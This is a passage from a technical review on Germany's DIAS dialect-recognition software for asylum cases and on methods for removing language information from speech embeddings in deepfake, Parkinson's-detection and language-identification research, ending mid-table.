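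The boundaries between the categories are also disputed. Mark Liberman, who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied most of the training data, told AlgorithmWatch that drawing sharp lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", though its article *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* notes that he is not an expert on these languages. His doubt is more convincing for Iranian Persian and Dari, which are varieties of the same language, than for Pashto, which is a separate language.

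### How many contradictory results are wrong

Suppose 1,000 people take the test, 900 of them are telling the truth about their origin, and DIAS is right 87% of the time for everyone. The numbers are invented, except for the 87%.

| | Result supports the applicant | Result contradicts the applicant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 783 | 117 | 900 |
| Untruthful | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| Total | 796 | 204 | 1,000 |

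Of the 204 people whose results contradict their claims, 117 are telling the truth, so 57% of the flags are wrong. As with rare deepfakes, false flags outnumber correct ones because so few of the people tested are untruthful. At this accuracy, most flags are correct only if more than 13% of applicants are untruthful. If 20% are untruthful, 37% of flags are wrong. If 10% are untruthful but accuracy is 73%, the 2022 rate for Dari and Farsi, 77% of flags are wrong.

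A flag is still evidence, because in the example it raises the probability that an applicant is untruthful from 10% to 43%. That is a good reason to ask more questions, but the claim is still more likely to be true than false. A supporting result raises the probability that the applicant is truthful from 90% to 98%, which is useful to someone with no papers.

The real proportions of truthful and untruthful applicants are unknown. In the first half of 2023, 19% of results failed to support the applicant, close to the 20.4% in the example, but a program with 81% accuracy would also produce 19% if every applicant were truthful. The example also simplifies by assuming that DIAS is equally accurate for truthful and untruthful people. It would probably detect more than 87% of Moroccans posing as Syrians, because any result other than Levantine would count against them, but hardly any Lebanese,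 who also speak Levantine Arabic.

### The government's case and the critics' case

The government argues that DIAS provides information early, speeds up procedures, reduces fraud and gives officials one more piece of evidence when documents are missing. It describes the result as one indication among many, with no value as proof, and says that a person always decides. These are reasonable arguments for using a weak test, provided officials do not give it too much weight.

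There is little evidence on how officials weigh a DIAS result in the final decision. The office could not tell Beck, and it gives officials no specific training on the software's limits or on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. An applicant without a passport may have little besides their own account to challenge the result. The result is also in the file before the interview, so Manzotti doubts that interviewers can approach the applicant without prejudice. AlgorithmWatch states that DIAS has strongly influenced some cases but does not describe them.

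Official descriptions of the software conflict. In 2022, the government told parliament that DIAS results can neither confirm nor refute a claim about origin. An undated internal instruction, the office's *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, says the software can support the "verification or falsification" of the country of origin.

Manzotti also criticises the office for accepting a much higher risk of error in its own evidence than in applicants' claims. Its instructions require the test whenever it cannot establish an applicant's nationality with certainty, although refugee law normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

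No independent test of DIAS is public. The government said in 2022 that it was preparing to involve a German university, and the technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024. As of June 2026, the results were unpublished and had no publication date. In *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (2025), Mrkaja calls the office's digital tools expensive, error-prone and rarely helpful.

### Interest from other European states

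In 2022, Germany was discussing wider cooperation on language analysis, modelled on DIAS, with Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. It had demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland. The German government said that no other country had received the software.

In a 2023 strategy, the EU's asylum agency proposed a shared platform that would use an automatic language detector first and then a pool of human analysts. The agency expects the platform to take ten years to build.

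Manzotti warns that such a tool could do more harm under the EU's new asylum rules, which have applied since June 2026. Officials must now screen arrivals within seven days at the border, or three days inside the country, and record a nationality. People from countries whose citizens rarely receive protection then go into a faster border procedure with fewer safeguards. Applicants can have an objection noted, but they cannot challenge the record during screening. Manzotti predicts that a detector will be used at this stage, although the screening rules do not mention language analysis.

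### The law in late 2026

Section 16 of Germany's Asylum Act allows the office to record an applicant's speech to determine their country or region of origin, provided that it informs them first. The office keeps the recordings for ten years after the case closes.

Beck accepts that this is a legitimate legal basis but sees possible conflicts with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The right to data protection requires fair processing, which is doubtful because the office last checked its training data thoroughly in 2023. The ban on discrimination may protect people from border regions and speakers of minority dialects, for whom the results are less reliable. The right to an effective remedy is of little use if applicants cannot find out how the software reached its result or how much weight that result carried. German courts have not settled these questions, and no case on DIAS was pending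 in June 2026. In February 2023, the Federal Administrative Court ruled on a related tool, finding that the office had acted unlawfully when it searched an asylum seeker's phone.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. However, the Bundesregierung (2025) says that each federal authority classifies its own systems, so the office is the first to judge whether DIAS is high-risk.

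A new bill would give the office more freedom to develop such software. The cabinet adopted it on 29 July 2026 (Rhein-Zeitung, *Bundeskabinett*, 2026), and parliament was still debating it in late November (Köver and Biselli, *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, 2026). The bill would let migration authorities train and test AI systems on applicants' personal data, including biometric data if they take precautions. The government has so far said that the office's own recordings were anonymised before being used to train the Arabic models.

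More recordings would not necessarily make DIAS more accurate, because the office uses the software on people whose origin it cannot verify. If the office labelled new training recordings according to its own past decisions, DIAS would learn any mistakes in those decisions, including mistakes caused by earlier DIAS results.

The Bundesministerium des Innern's draft law of June 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*, leaves decisions with staff and requires authorities to ensure that "discriminatory algorithms" neither develop nor come into use. Its clauses set no test for this. An obvious test for DIAS would be to compare false positive rates between dialects and nationalities, using recordings of people whose origin is certain.

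Priebe and Känner (2026) argue in *Lieber schlecht als recht* that the bill fails to provide the legally secure framework it promises. Reuter (2026) reports in *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren* that dozens of organisations have warned against the bill, and that experts find its rules on data protection, evaluation and transparency inadequate. The June draft provides for an evaluation at least every five years, which would also examine whether authorities had avoided discriminatory algorithms.

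## Removing the language component from the representation

A dialect identifier such as DIAS needs the language information in a recording, but for a deepfake detector or a medical screening test it is a nuisance. Several research groups have tried to remove it from the embedding before the classifier head uses it. If a change of language moves embeddings in roughly the same directions for every speaker, they can use simple linear algebra to estimate the language-dependent part of each embedding and subtract it, without retraining the encoder.

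### Erasing a concept from embeddings

The technique comes from research on text. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to keep classifiers from relying on a person's gender or race. They trained a linear probe for the attribute, took its weight vector w and removed the component of every embedding x that lies along it:

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

Removing a probe's direction from the representation makes that probe useless, but a new one can often find the attribute in another direction. Researchers therefore trained a new probe, removed its direction as well, and repeated. On word embeddings, a linear classifier initially separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0% right.

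Many rounds of projection may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the other information less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved what such a projection has to achieve. A linear classifier cannot improve on a constant guess about a recording's group if, and only if, all the groups have the same average embedding. Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

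x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all embeddings. The matrix W rescales the space so that embeddings vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the group averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If every recording's group is known, an even smaller change is enough, which is to subtract the group's centroid from each recording's embedding and add μ. Belrose and colleagues show that this is the same as regressing the embeddings on the group labels and keeping the part the labels don't predict. Two of the speech methods below use closely related calculations.

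Linear erasure can work well for removing language from text embeddings. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied LEACE to embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French. The two languages had formed separate clusters, which merged into one after erasure. The paper suggests that LEACE helps most when the unwanted attribute dominates the embeddings, as language did there.

### Shifting centroids to detect Parkinson's disease

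Parkinson's disease often causes dysarthria, an impairment of the movements of speech. Researchers train classifiers to detect it in recordings, but few languages have collections of patients' speech. In *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026), Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on patients in two languages and tested them on patients in a third, the target language. The training data for the target language came only from healthy speakers.

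The recordings came from 100 Czech, 176 German and 100 Colombian Spanish speakers, half of them patients, repeating "pa-ta-ka" as fast as they could. Although everyone made the same sounds, a probe could still identify the speaker's language 96% of the time. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the target language itself as a sign of health, because every speaker of that language in the training data is healthy.

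To block the shortcut, Hernandez and colleagues moved the embeddings of the other two languages onto the target language:

x′ = x − μ_source + μ_target

Both centroids are averages over healthy speakers in the training data, so the shift should leave the effect of the disease in place. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the shifted representations, with a threshold chosen to detect at least 90% of the patients in the training data. The table shows its sensitivity (the share of patients it detected) and specificity (the share of healthy speakers it cleared) in the target language, without and with the shift. The last column is the balanced accuracy, calculated as the average of the other two.

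| Target language | Encoder | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | HuBERT | 0.35 → 0.93 | 0.98 → 0.43 | 0.665 → 0.680 |
| Czech | WavLM | 0.26 → 0.90 | 0.97 → 0.32 | 0.615 → 0.610 |
| Czech | XLS-R | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.31 | 0.695 → 0.560 |
| German | HuBERT | 0.28 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.54 | 0.590 → 0.595 |
| German | WavLM | 0.28 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.48 | 0.575 → 0.575 |
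| German | XLS-R | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.40 | 0.695 → 0.575 |
| Spanish | HuBERT | 0.29 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.61 | 0.640 → 0.720 |
| Spanish | WavLM | 0.20 → 0.83 | 0.96 → 0.53 | 0.580 → 0.680 |
| Spanish | XLS-R | 0.55 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.675 → 0.655 |

Without the shift, the classifiers missed most patients, as expected if they relied on the shortcut. The shift let them detect far more patients, but they also wrongly flagged far more healthy people. Balanced accuracy, averaged over the nine rows, fell from 0.637 to 0.628. It rose clearly for Spanish with HuBERT and WavLM, fell clearly for Czech and German with XLS-R, and otherwise changed little. In Czech and German, XLS-R without the shift did better than every shifted classifier.

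Hernandez and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of positive results that are correct. With HuBERT on Czech, F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.74. But F1 ignores healthy people whom the classifier correctly clears, so a classifier can raise its score by calling more people ill. When half the speakers are patients, as here, labelling everyone a patient gives an F1 of 0.67. Four of the nine shifted classifiers scored below that.

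Much of the gain therefore comes from trading one type of error for the other. That still has some value for screening, where missing a patient is the worse mistake, because the threshold chosen in training now comes closer to the intended 90%. However, a developer might get a similar result from the original embeddings by lowering the threshold until, say, half of the healthy target-language speakers fail the test. The study does not try this, nor does it report the AUC, which would show whether the shift improved the separation between patients and healthy speakers across thresholds.

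When the training data included patients who spoke the target language, the shift made little difference. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.66 for classifiers trained on that language alone, 0.68 for those trained on all three languages, and 0.69 for those trained on all three with the shift.

#### What the language probe shows

After the shift, the language probe's accuracy fell from 96% to between 29% and 34%, depending on the target language, which is close to the 33% expected from guessing. Hernandez and colleagues take this as evidence that the shift removed the language structure. But they had trained the probe on healthy speakers, and the shift had just aligned those speakers' averages across languages. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe can learn next to nothing from groups with equal averages, so a result near chance was almost guaranteed.

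A later study of the same three languages, *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), tested language classifiers separately on healthy speakers and patients. On a scale where guessing scores 0.33 and a perfect classifier scores 1, the shift reduced the score from 0.99 to 0.76 for healthy speakers but only from 0.98 to 0.94 for patients. This may be because the patients differ between the collections. The Spanish-speaking patients had more severe symptoms on average than the Czech ones, so aligning the centroids of the healthy speakers does not necessarily align those of the patients.

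### Regressing the embeddings on language

A centroid shift needs recordings from the target language. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* replaces the language label with a description that exists for any recording: a 256-number embedding g from the language identification version of ECAPA-TDNN. The researchers fit a matrix M that predicts the detector's embedding x from g, using only genuine speech in the training languages, and subtract the prediction:

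M = the matrix that minimises Σ ‖xᵢ − M gᵢ‖² + λ‖M‖²

x′ = x − M g

The penalty λ, which makes this a ridge regression, keeps the entries of M small so that M does not fit noise. Leaving fakes out of the fit should keep the signs of synthesis in x′. Bafna and Wiesner showed that ECAPA-TDNN often classifies speech with a foreign accent as a foreign language, so the subtraction probably removes some accent information too. The study does not test the subtraction on accented speech.

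The researchers trained linear heads on every combination of six South and Southeast Asian languages and tested them on the languages left out. The table gives the average equal error rates over six encoders and the rates for XLS-R alone.

| Languages left out | Six encoders, original | Six encoders, after subtraction | XLS-R, original | XLS-R, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.08% | 3.73% | 1.62% | 1.58% |
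| 2 | 5.42% | 4.76% | 2.36% | 2.14% |
| 3 | 7.06% | 6.19% | 3.59% | 2.89% |
| 4 | 9.83% | 8.19% | 6.36% | 4.24% |
| 5 | 14.67% | 12.44% | 11.56% | 7.77% |

Every encoder improved in every row, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The average improvement was still modest, at 9% to 17% of the original error.

The subtraction helped mostly between distant languages. With one training language, the XLS-R detector's equal error rate fell from 11.7% to 9.2% when one language was South Asian and the other Southeast Asian, but rose from 3.3% to 4.1% when both came from the same area. Detectors built on MMS and on multilingual HuBERT got slightly worse between mainland languages, such as Thai, and maritime ones, such as Malay. In these cases, the subtraction probably removed useful information along with the language component.

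Varied training data helped more than subtracting the language component. With two training languages from the same area, subtraction reduced the XLS-R detector's equal error rate from 10.8% to 6.4%. Training on a more varied pair gave 3.0% without subtraction.

It is also unclear whether aligning the languages reduced the error. Subtraction brought the centroids of genuine speech in different languages 70% closer together for wav2vec 2.0 and only 44% closer for MMS, yet the error fell more for MMS (22% to 31%) than for wav2vec 2.0 (9% to 15%). When five languages were left out, the researchers fitted M on genuine speech in a single language, so it could reflect only differences between recordings in that language. Those include differences in voice and recording quality, and removing them may account for part of the gain.

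The equal error rate uses the best threshold for each test, so it does not show whether a single threshold would now produce similar false positive rates in, for example, Hindi and Malay. Aligning genuine speech across languages should help with this, but the study does not measure it.

#### The same method for Parkinson's disease

Kim, Yeo and colleagues applied the regression to the Parkinson's recordings, fitting M on healthy speakers. Averaged over five encoders, three speaking tasks and three target languages, the F1 score was 0.52 with the original embeddings, 0.67 with the centroid shift and 0.87 with the regression. The regression also cut the language classifier's score to 0.47 for healthy speakers and 0.62 for patients, well below the scores with the centroid shift.

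The F1 scores are much less impressive than they look, because each test set contained all the target-language patients but only a fifth of the healthy speakers. Patients outnumbered healthy people five to one, so calling everyone a patient would have given an F1 of 0.91. If a classifier detects 90% of the patients, its F1 can range only from 0.86, if it wrongly flags every healthy speaker, to 0.95, if it flags none of them. The score therefore contains almost no information about false alarms. Kim, Yeo and colleagues list better specificity as future work.

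The regression may also have overfitted. The main results use no penalty, and the training data in each test had fewer than 200 healthy speakers. A regression with 256 inputs can normally reproduce that few examples exactly. If this happened, x′ would be zero for every healthy speaker in training, and patients would stand out simply because the researchers had not fitted the map to them. New healthy speakers would stand out for the same reason, and the classifier would flag them too.

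The published results fit this explanation. F1 generally rose as the penalty shrank. With a small penalty, the median patient lay 7.5 to 10.8 times as far from the overall average as the median healthy speaker, which Kim, Yeo and colleagues attribute to the varied symptoms of the disease. Measuring specificity on healthy speakers not used to fit the map would show which explanation is right. The deepfake study is less prone to this problem because it fitted the map to individual recordings, kept a penalty of 0.1 and found that the results changed little for other values up to 1.

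### Removing one direction for accented English

The projection in Kim, Lee and colleagues' study of language identification is the simplest of the three. It aims to stop MMS-LID from taking accented English for the speaker's first language, without the extra phone transcriber that Bafna and Wiesner used. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate native English from native speech in the other languages concerned, using the FLEURS collection and no accented English. They scaled its weight vector to length 1, giving a direction û, and removed each embedding's component along it:

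x′ = x − (û · x) û

This is a single round of the procedure in *Null It Out*. The result goes to the original head, which stays unchanged.

Removing the direction that separates English from Hindi can help a system tell them apart, as the invented numbers below illustrate. Suppose the head calculates a score for English by subtracting twice the coordinate along û from the other evidence in the embedding, and answers "English" if the score is positive.

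| Speech | Coordinate along û | Other evidence for English | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | −3 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Native Hindi | 3 | −5 | −11 | −5 |
| English with a Hindi accent | 2.5 | 3 | −2 | 3 |

The accent places the third recording close to Hindi along û, and this outweighs the other evidence. Native speech has enough other evidence to be labeled correctly without this coordinate. The study found the same arrangement in real embeddings, with accented English between the two native groups.

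The researchers tested five versions of MMS-LID, which cover between 256 and 4,017 languages. The rates given earlier for accented English are the largest version's results before the projection, which were 14% on Svarah (a collection of Indian English), 57% on L2-ARCTIC and 93% on ALLSSTAR. Across the five versions, the projection raised the rate by 51 to 71 percentage points on Svarah and 17 to 24 on L2-ARCTIC. It made little difference on ALLSSTAR, where there were few errors to correct. Results for native English and for native speech in the other languages hardly changed.

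These are the clearest gains of any method in this group because the measure is a plain count of correct labels, and the researchers estimated û from one collection and tested it on others. The gain was also largest for the groups whose English was hardest for Whisper to predict, a rough measure of accent strength (correlation 0.77).

Removing any of 20 random directions did not help, but this is a weak control because removing one random direction from a space with hundreds of dimensions changes an embedding very little. A better comparison would remove a direction that separates two unrelated languages. The study also does not test the opposite confusion, such as mistaking an English speaker's Hindi for English. The direction is specific to English, so a service that also has to recognise Polish-accented German would need a separate direction for German, and would have to choose which to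 apply before identifying the language.

### Nonlinear traces and wider scatter

Giving each group the same average embedding stops only linear classifiers from recovering the attribute. In a test from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), a nonlinear classifier predicted the attribute with 88.0% accuracy from the original embeddings and 84.5% after LEACE, when guessing would give 50%. Two nonlinear erasure methods reduced this to about 54%, while accuracy on the main task fell from 75.8% to 73.9%. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless its designers know exactly how the data were generated.

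A head with a single linear layer cannot use nonlinear traces of language, but many deepfake detectors have deeper heads that can. Retraining even a linear head can undo part of the benefit. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from embeddings of short biographies and measured how much more often a classifier recognised the professions of people of one gender than of the other. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the altered embeddings. The Parkinson's and deepfake studies all retrain the head, but the language identification study does not.

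Subtracting a centroid also does not change the scatter of a group's embeddings. This limits its usefulness for speech recognition, where scatter is probably the larger cause of unequal errors. The ridge regression subtracts a different amount from each recording, so it can reduce scatter, but only the part that a language identification embedding predicts.

### New speakers and new languages

An erasure method's guarantee applies to the data it was fitted on. To test erasure on new speakers, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, estimated the directions that identify speakers in HuBERT from 40 people and removed them from the speech of 40 others. All five methods they compared left a lot of speaker information behind, though LEACE did best overall.

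Estimating the directions from 1,172 speakers helped only slightly while the number of directions stayed at 40. Removing up to 500 directions hid the speakers better and did little harm to phone recognition, but the removed part contained more and more phonetic information. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with languages, because any collection covers only some of the languages people speak. Removing the differences between three known languages should be easier than removing "language" in general.

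### When language overlaps with the task

Sometimes the language component contains information useful for classification. Matsui Smola and Smola showed that if fakes are more common in one language than in another, embeddings with the same distribution in both languages, overall and within each class, are useless for detecting fakes. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the same problem arises for linear heads even when only the averages have to match.

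Suppose that fakes make up a share π_A of the recordings in language A and π_B in language B, and that genuine speech averages m₀ and fakes average m₁ in both. The overall averages of the two languages are then equal only if

(π_A − π_B)(m₁ − m₀) = 0

When the shares differ, m₁ must equal m₀, and no linear head can then tell fakes from genuine speech.

Subtracting each language's average score can create a bias where none existed if the proportion of fakes differs between languages. In the earlier example, genuine recordings score 0 on average and fakes score 3. Suppose scores are distributed the same way in both languages, so that a threshold of 1.5 gives error rates of 6.7% in each. If 80% of the recordings in A and 20% of those in B are fake, the average score is 2.4 in A and 0.6 in B. Subtracting these averages moves the genuine recordings to −2.4 in A and −0.6 in B, and the fakes to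 0.6 and 2.4. The best single threshold is now 0, at which the detector wrongly flags 27.4% of genuine recordings in B and 0.8% in A.

Estimating the centroids on genuine or healthy speech alone, as the deepfake and Parkinson's studies do, avoids this, but it assumes that synthesis or disease changes embeddings in the same way in every language. He and colleagues instead propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each class. They tested it on photographs and chest X-rays, not speech. On the X-rays, the attribute to be hidden was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is closely linked to the diagnosis. Ordinary LEACE reduced diagnostic accuracy and still left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the lost accuracy and hid the tube about as well.

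Dialect can overlap with a task in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to judge whether tweets were happy or sad, and varied how closely mood was linked to African American English. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in that dialect, the gap between dialects in the share of tweets classified correctly was 0.45. Erasing dialect reduced the gap to 0.15, but overall accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that accuracy was probably lost because the classifier could no longer use dialect as a shortcut, since dialect did predict mood in those data. When the dialects were evenly mixed, erasure lowered accuracy by one point and narrowed the gap only from 0.19 to 0.16. Most of the bias that remained in the balanced data must therefore have come from something other than a linear trace of dialect.

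### Differences between collections

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that each of their languages comes from a different collection, so their "language" centroids also reflect the microphones, rooms and recruitment methods of three research groups. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues (2026) tested nine encoders on the same Czech, German and Spanish collections to measure how much this could matter. They compared balanced accuracy under several changes with balanced accuracy when training and test recordings came from the same collection.

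| What changed between training and test | Average change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A second recording of the same speakers | −1.9 points |
| Clean or noisy recording conditions, both in Spanish | −12.5 points |
| Language and collection | −16.3 points |

Changing the recording conditions within one language thus produced most of the performance loss that changing both the language and the collection did. The comparison is rough because the noisy Spanish recordings came from 40 other speakers, the set of speaking tasks was not the same in every test, and the results varied widely between encoders. Going from clean training data to noisy test data also reduced performance about twice as much as the reverse. Multilingual encoders had no consistent advantage over English ones when the language changed, although one might expect them to if language were the main obstacle.

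A centroid shift removes an offset regardless of its source, so it can correct for a microphone as well as a language. But the correction then applies only to that microphone. A Czech clinic that wanted to use the classifier would have to record healthy Czech speakers on its own equipment and compute a new centroid.

Even a perfect correction might not make these classifiers specific to Parkinson's disease. Kopar and colleagues applied them to a separate group of German speakers with Parkinson's, dementia or neither. Only 9 of 540 combinations of encoder, task and training collection separated Parkinson's patients from healthy people even moderately well, and none of those nine distinguished Parkinson's from dementia. The groups were small (18 people with Parkinson's and 36 with dementia), and Kopar and colleagues describe the result as a lack of evidence for specificity rather than proof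 against it.

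## Remedies in data, training and thresholds

Developers can also leave language information in the embeddings and instead change the training recordings, the training objective, or the score threshold, which is the only one of the three they can change without retraining the system.

### Balancing and adding data

Irish is a good test of balanced training data because it has three main dialects (Ulster, Connacht and Munster) and no spoken standard. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned XLS-R for transcription on different mixes of the three. They tested every version on the same 2.5 hours of speech by new speakers, split evenly between the dialects. The table shows the word error rates.

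| Training data | Hours | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set, balanced | 53.5 | 37.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Small set plus 30 hours of Ulster | 83.5 | 31.0% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| Small set plus 30 hours of Connacht | 83.5 | 34.9% | 28.8% | 26.3% |
| Small set plus 30 hours of Munster | 83.5 | 34.5% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Large set, balanced | 143.5 | 26.3% | 23.7% | 20.0% |
| Large set without Ulster | 97.9 | 46.1% | 28.0% | 22.8% |

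Balanced data did not give equal accuracy across dialects. Nearly tripling the balanced data lowered every dialect's error rate, but the gap between Ulster and Munster narrowed only from 6.7 to 6.3 points. Adding only Ulster speech narrowed the gap to 5.2 points and gave the lowest overall error rate of the three additions.

Ulster speakers probably do worse because their dialect differs most from the other two, so they gain less from the two-thirds of the data in those dialects. Connacht speakers benefited about equally from any added dialect. But the test set has only about 50 minutes of speech per dialect, so a few unclear Ulster speakers could account for part of the gap.

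Balancing the training data can also equalise error rates by making the system worse for everyone. Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *What You Train Is What You Get*, trained deepfake detectors on WavLM embeddings with different proportions of men's and women's speech. The sex with less training data nearly always had the higher error rate. With all the women's recordings and a quarter of the men's, the equal error rates for men and women differed by 1.9 points. The difference fell to 0.4 points with three-quarters of the men's recordings and 0.3 with all of them.

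The fully balanced detectors had equal error rates of about 2.2% for both sexes, while those trained on three-quarters of the men's recordings had 1.1% for women and 1.6% for men. Choosing a detector only for its smaller gap would therefore mean more errors for both sexes. Balance also helped much less against synthesisers missing from training, where the gap was still 1.5 percentage points. The same speakers probably appear in the training and test data, so all these error rates may be too low.

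### Synthetic speech and voice conversion

Where real recordings are scarce, developers can generate synthetic speech. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge*, cloned the voices of their training speakers in ten languages, producing 349,500 clips from 3,495 real ones. A speaker verification system fine-tuned only on the clones had an equal error rate of 1.02%, close to the 0.95% of a system fine-tuned on about ten times as much real speech as was used for cloning. Adding the clones to the real speech gave no improvement. Cloning therefore looks useful mainly for languages with little data, although the ten languages in this study all have plenty.

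Synthetic accents might help speech recognisers. In their study of phoneme embeddings, Herron and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that recognisers represent artificial non-native speech much as they represent real non-native speech. However, a deepfake detector cannot use such speech as genuine examples, because the speech is fake.

*CO-VADA* uses voice conversion to stop emotion classifiers from associating an emotion with a type of speaker. It trains a first classifier briefly and selects the clips with the lowest loss (prediction error), which it assumes follow the data's dominant patterns. It then converts these clips to the voices of speakers from high-loss clips with the same emotion label, and trains a new classifier on the original and converted clips. The method doesn't require labels for the speakers' sex, age or race.

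One study tested voice conversion on acted English, using training data skewed so that one sex outnumbered the other by about 20 to 1 within each emotion. Converting selected pairs of clips reduced the gap between men and women in correctly detected emotions from 0.278 to 0.233 and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Converting randomly chosen pairs reduced the gap to 0.240, so the selection step added little. The study did not test accents or dialects. Voice conversion mostly keeps the source speaker's pronunciation, so it would probably not remove a link between an accent and an emotion in the training data.

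### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal trains an encoder to hide a property such as language. The developer attaches a second head that predicts the language from the embedding, then repeats three steps for each batch of recordings:

1. The program computes the loss of the task head and of the language head.
2. It adjusts each head to reduce that head's own loss.
3. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the task loss and increase the language loss.

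For an encoder weight θ, the third step is

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_language/∂θ)

where μ is the step size and λ sets how strongly the encoder should hide the language. Suppose that increasing θ raises the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the language loss at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training would lower θ. With λ = 1, the bracket equals −0.2, so the program raises θ instead, hiding the language at a small cost to the task.

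The gains in published tests are mostly small. When Li and colleagues applied the method to language, their equal error rate fell from 0.950% to 0.937%. Adjusting the scores for clip length, noise and similar properties then reduced it to 0.893%, a larger gain that needed no language labels.

Dao, Matrouf and Evans (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection*, first trained a deepfake detector's encoder to keep the speaker's identity, which lowered the average equal error rate over four test sets from 7.41% to 6.53%. Starting from that model, they then used gradient reversal to hide the speaker's identity, and the average fell to 6.13%, though the rate on one test set was higher than at the start. About two-thirds of the total improvement may therefore come from the additional training and not from hiding identity.

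A weakness of this method is that it only requires the language head to fail. A head that labels all Czech as Polish and all Polish as Czech is always wrong, but the embedding still separates the two languages perfectly. *SISER* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, instead trains the encoder until the second head assigns equal probability to every speaker. It also uses a larger head, because a small one can miss information that remains in the embedding. Standard gradient reversal also treats all frames alike, which can leave cues that are concentrated in a few parts of the recording, according to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026). An accent that affects only certain sounds would be an example.

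The choice of which label to hide during training also matters. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned encoders for transcription while hiding the identity of individual speakers. This removed information about age and gender from the later layers but left most of the information about dialect, ethnicity and whether the speaker was native. The gaps in recognition accuracy are larger for these last three. In their phoneme study, the same kind of training did not reduce the extra scatter in disadvantaged groups' embeddings.

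Using accent as the label might work better. *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition* (2018) took this approach and reported an average error reduction of 3.8% across regional accents of Mandarin, though with a system much older than today's encoders. The method's main advantage there was that it could use accented recordings without transcripts.

### Training for the worst-off group

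Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well overall while failing a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives each group a weight q and raises the weights of groups with a high loss L:

q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ q_k exp(η L_k)

The sum runs over all groups, and η sets how fast the weights change. The model then trains on the weighted losses, so errors on high-loss groups count for more.

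This fails if a group's loss is high for reasons that training cannot change. Suppose two languages start with equal weights, their losses stay at 2 and 1, and η is 0.1. After 50 updates, the first language has 99.3% of the weight and the second gets almost no training.

Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, found this problem in speech recognition, where the usual loss grows with the length of the recording. Their data had many long Spanish recordings, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight, although it was among the best-recognised languages. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO increased the error on the worst-performing language in 7 of 14 experiments and the average error in all 14.

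Their alternative, CTC-DRO, compares batches of about the same total duration and divides each loss in the exponent by q_g + α, which slows the growth of weights that are already large. In the example above, with α = 0.1, the weights settle at 70% and 30%. CTC-DRO lowered the error rate of the worst-performing language in every experiment. The largest improvement was in a set where Cantonese performed worst. Its character error rate fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, which is still far too high for practical use. The groups were languages, and most had only an hour of training data, so the gains may not extend to accents of a well-resourced language.

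Results for accents are mixed. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of fine-tuning recognisers on English conversations with 26 accents: ordinary fine-tuning, group DRO, and a combined objective that adds group DRO and two other penalties to the ordinary loss. Each cell gives the word error rate averaged over accents, then the gap in points between the best and worst accents.

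| Recogniser | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
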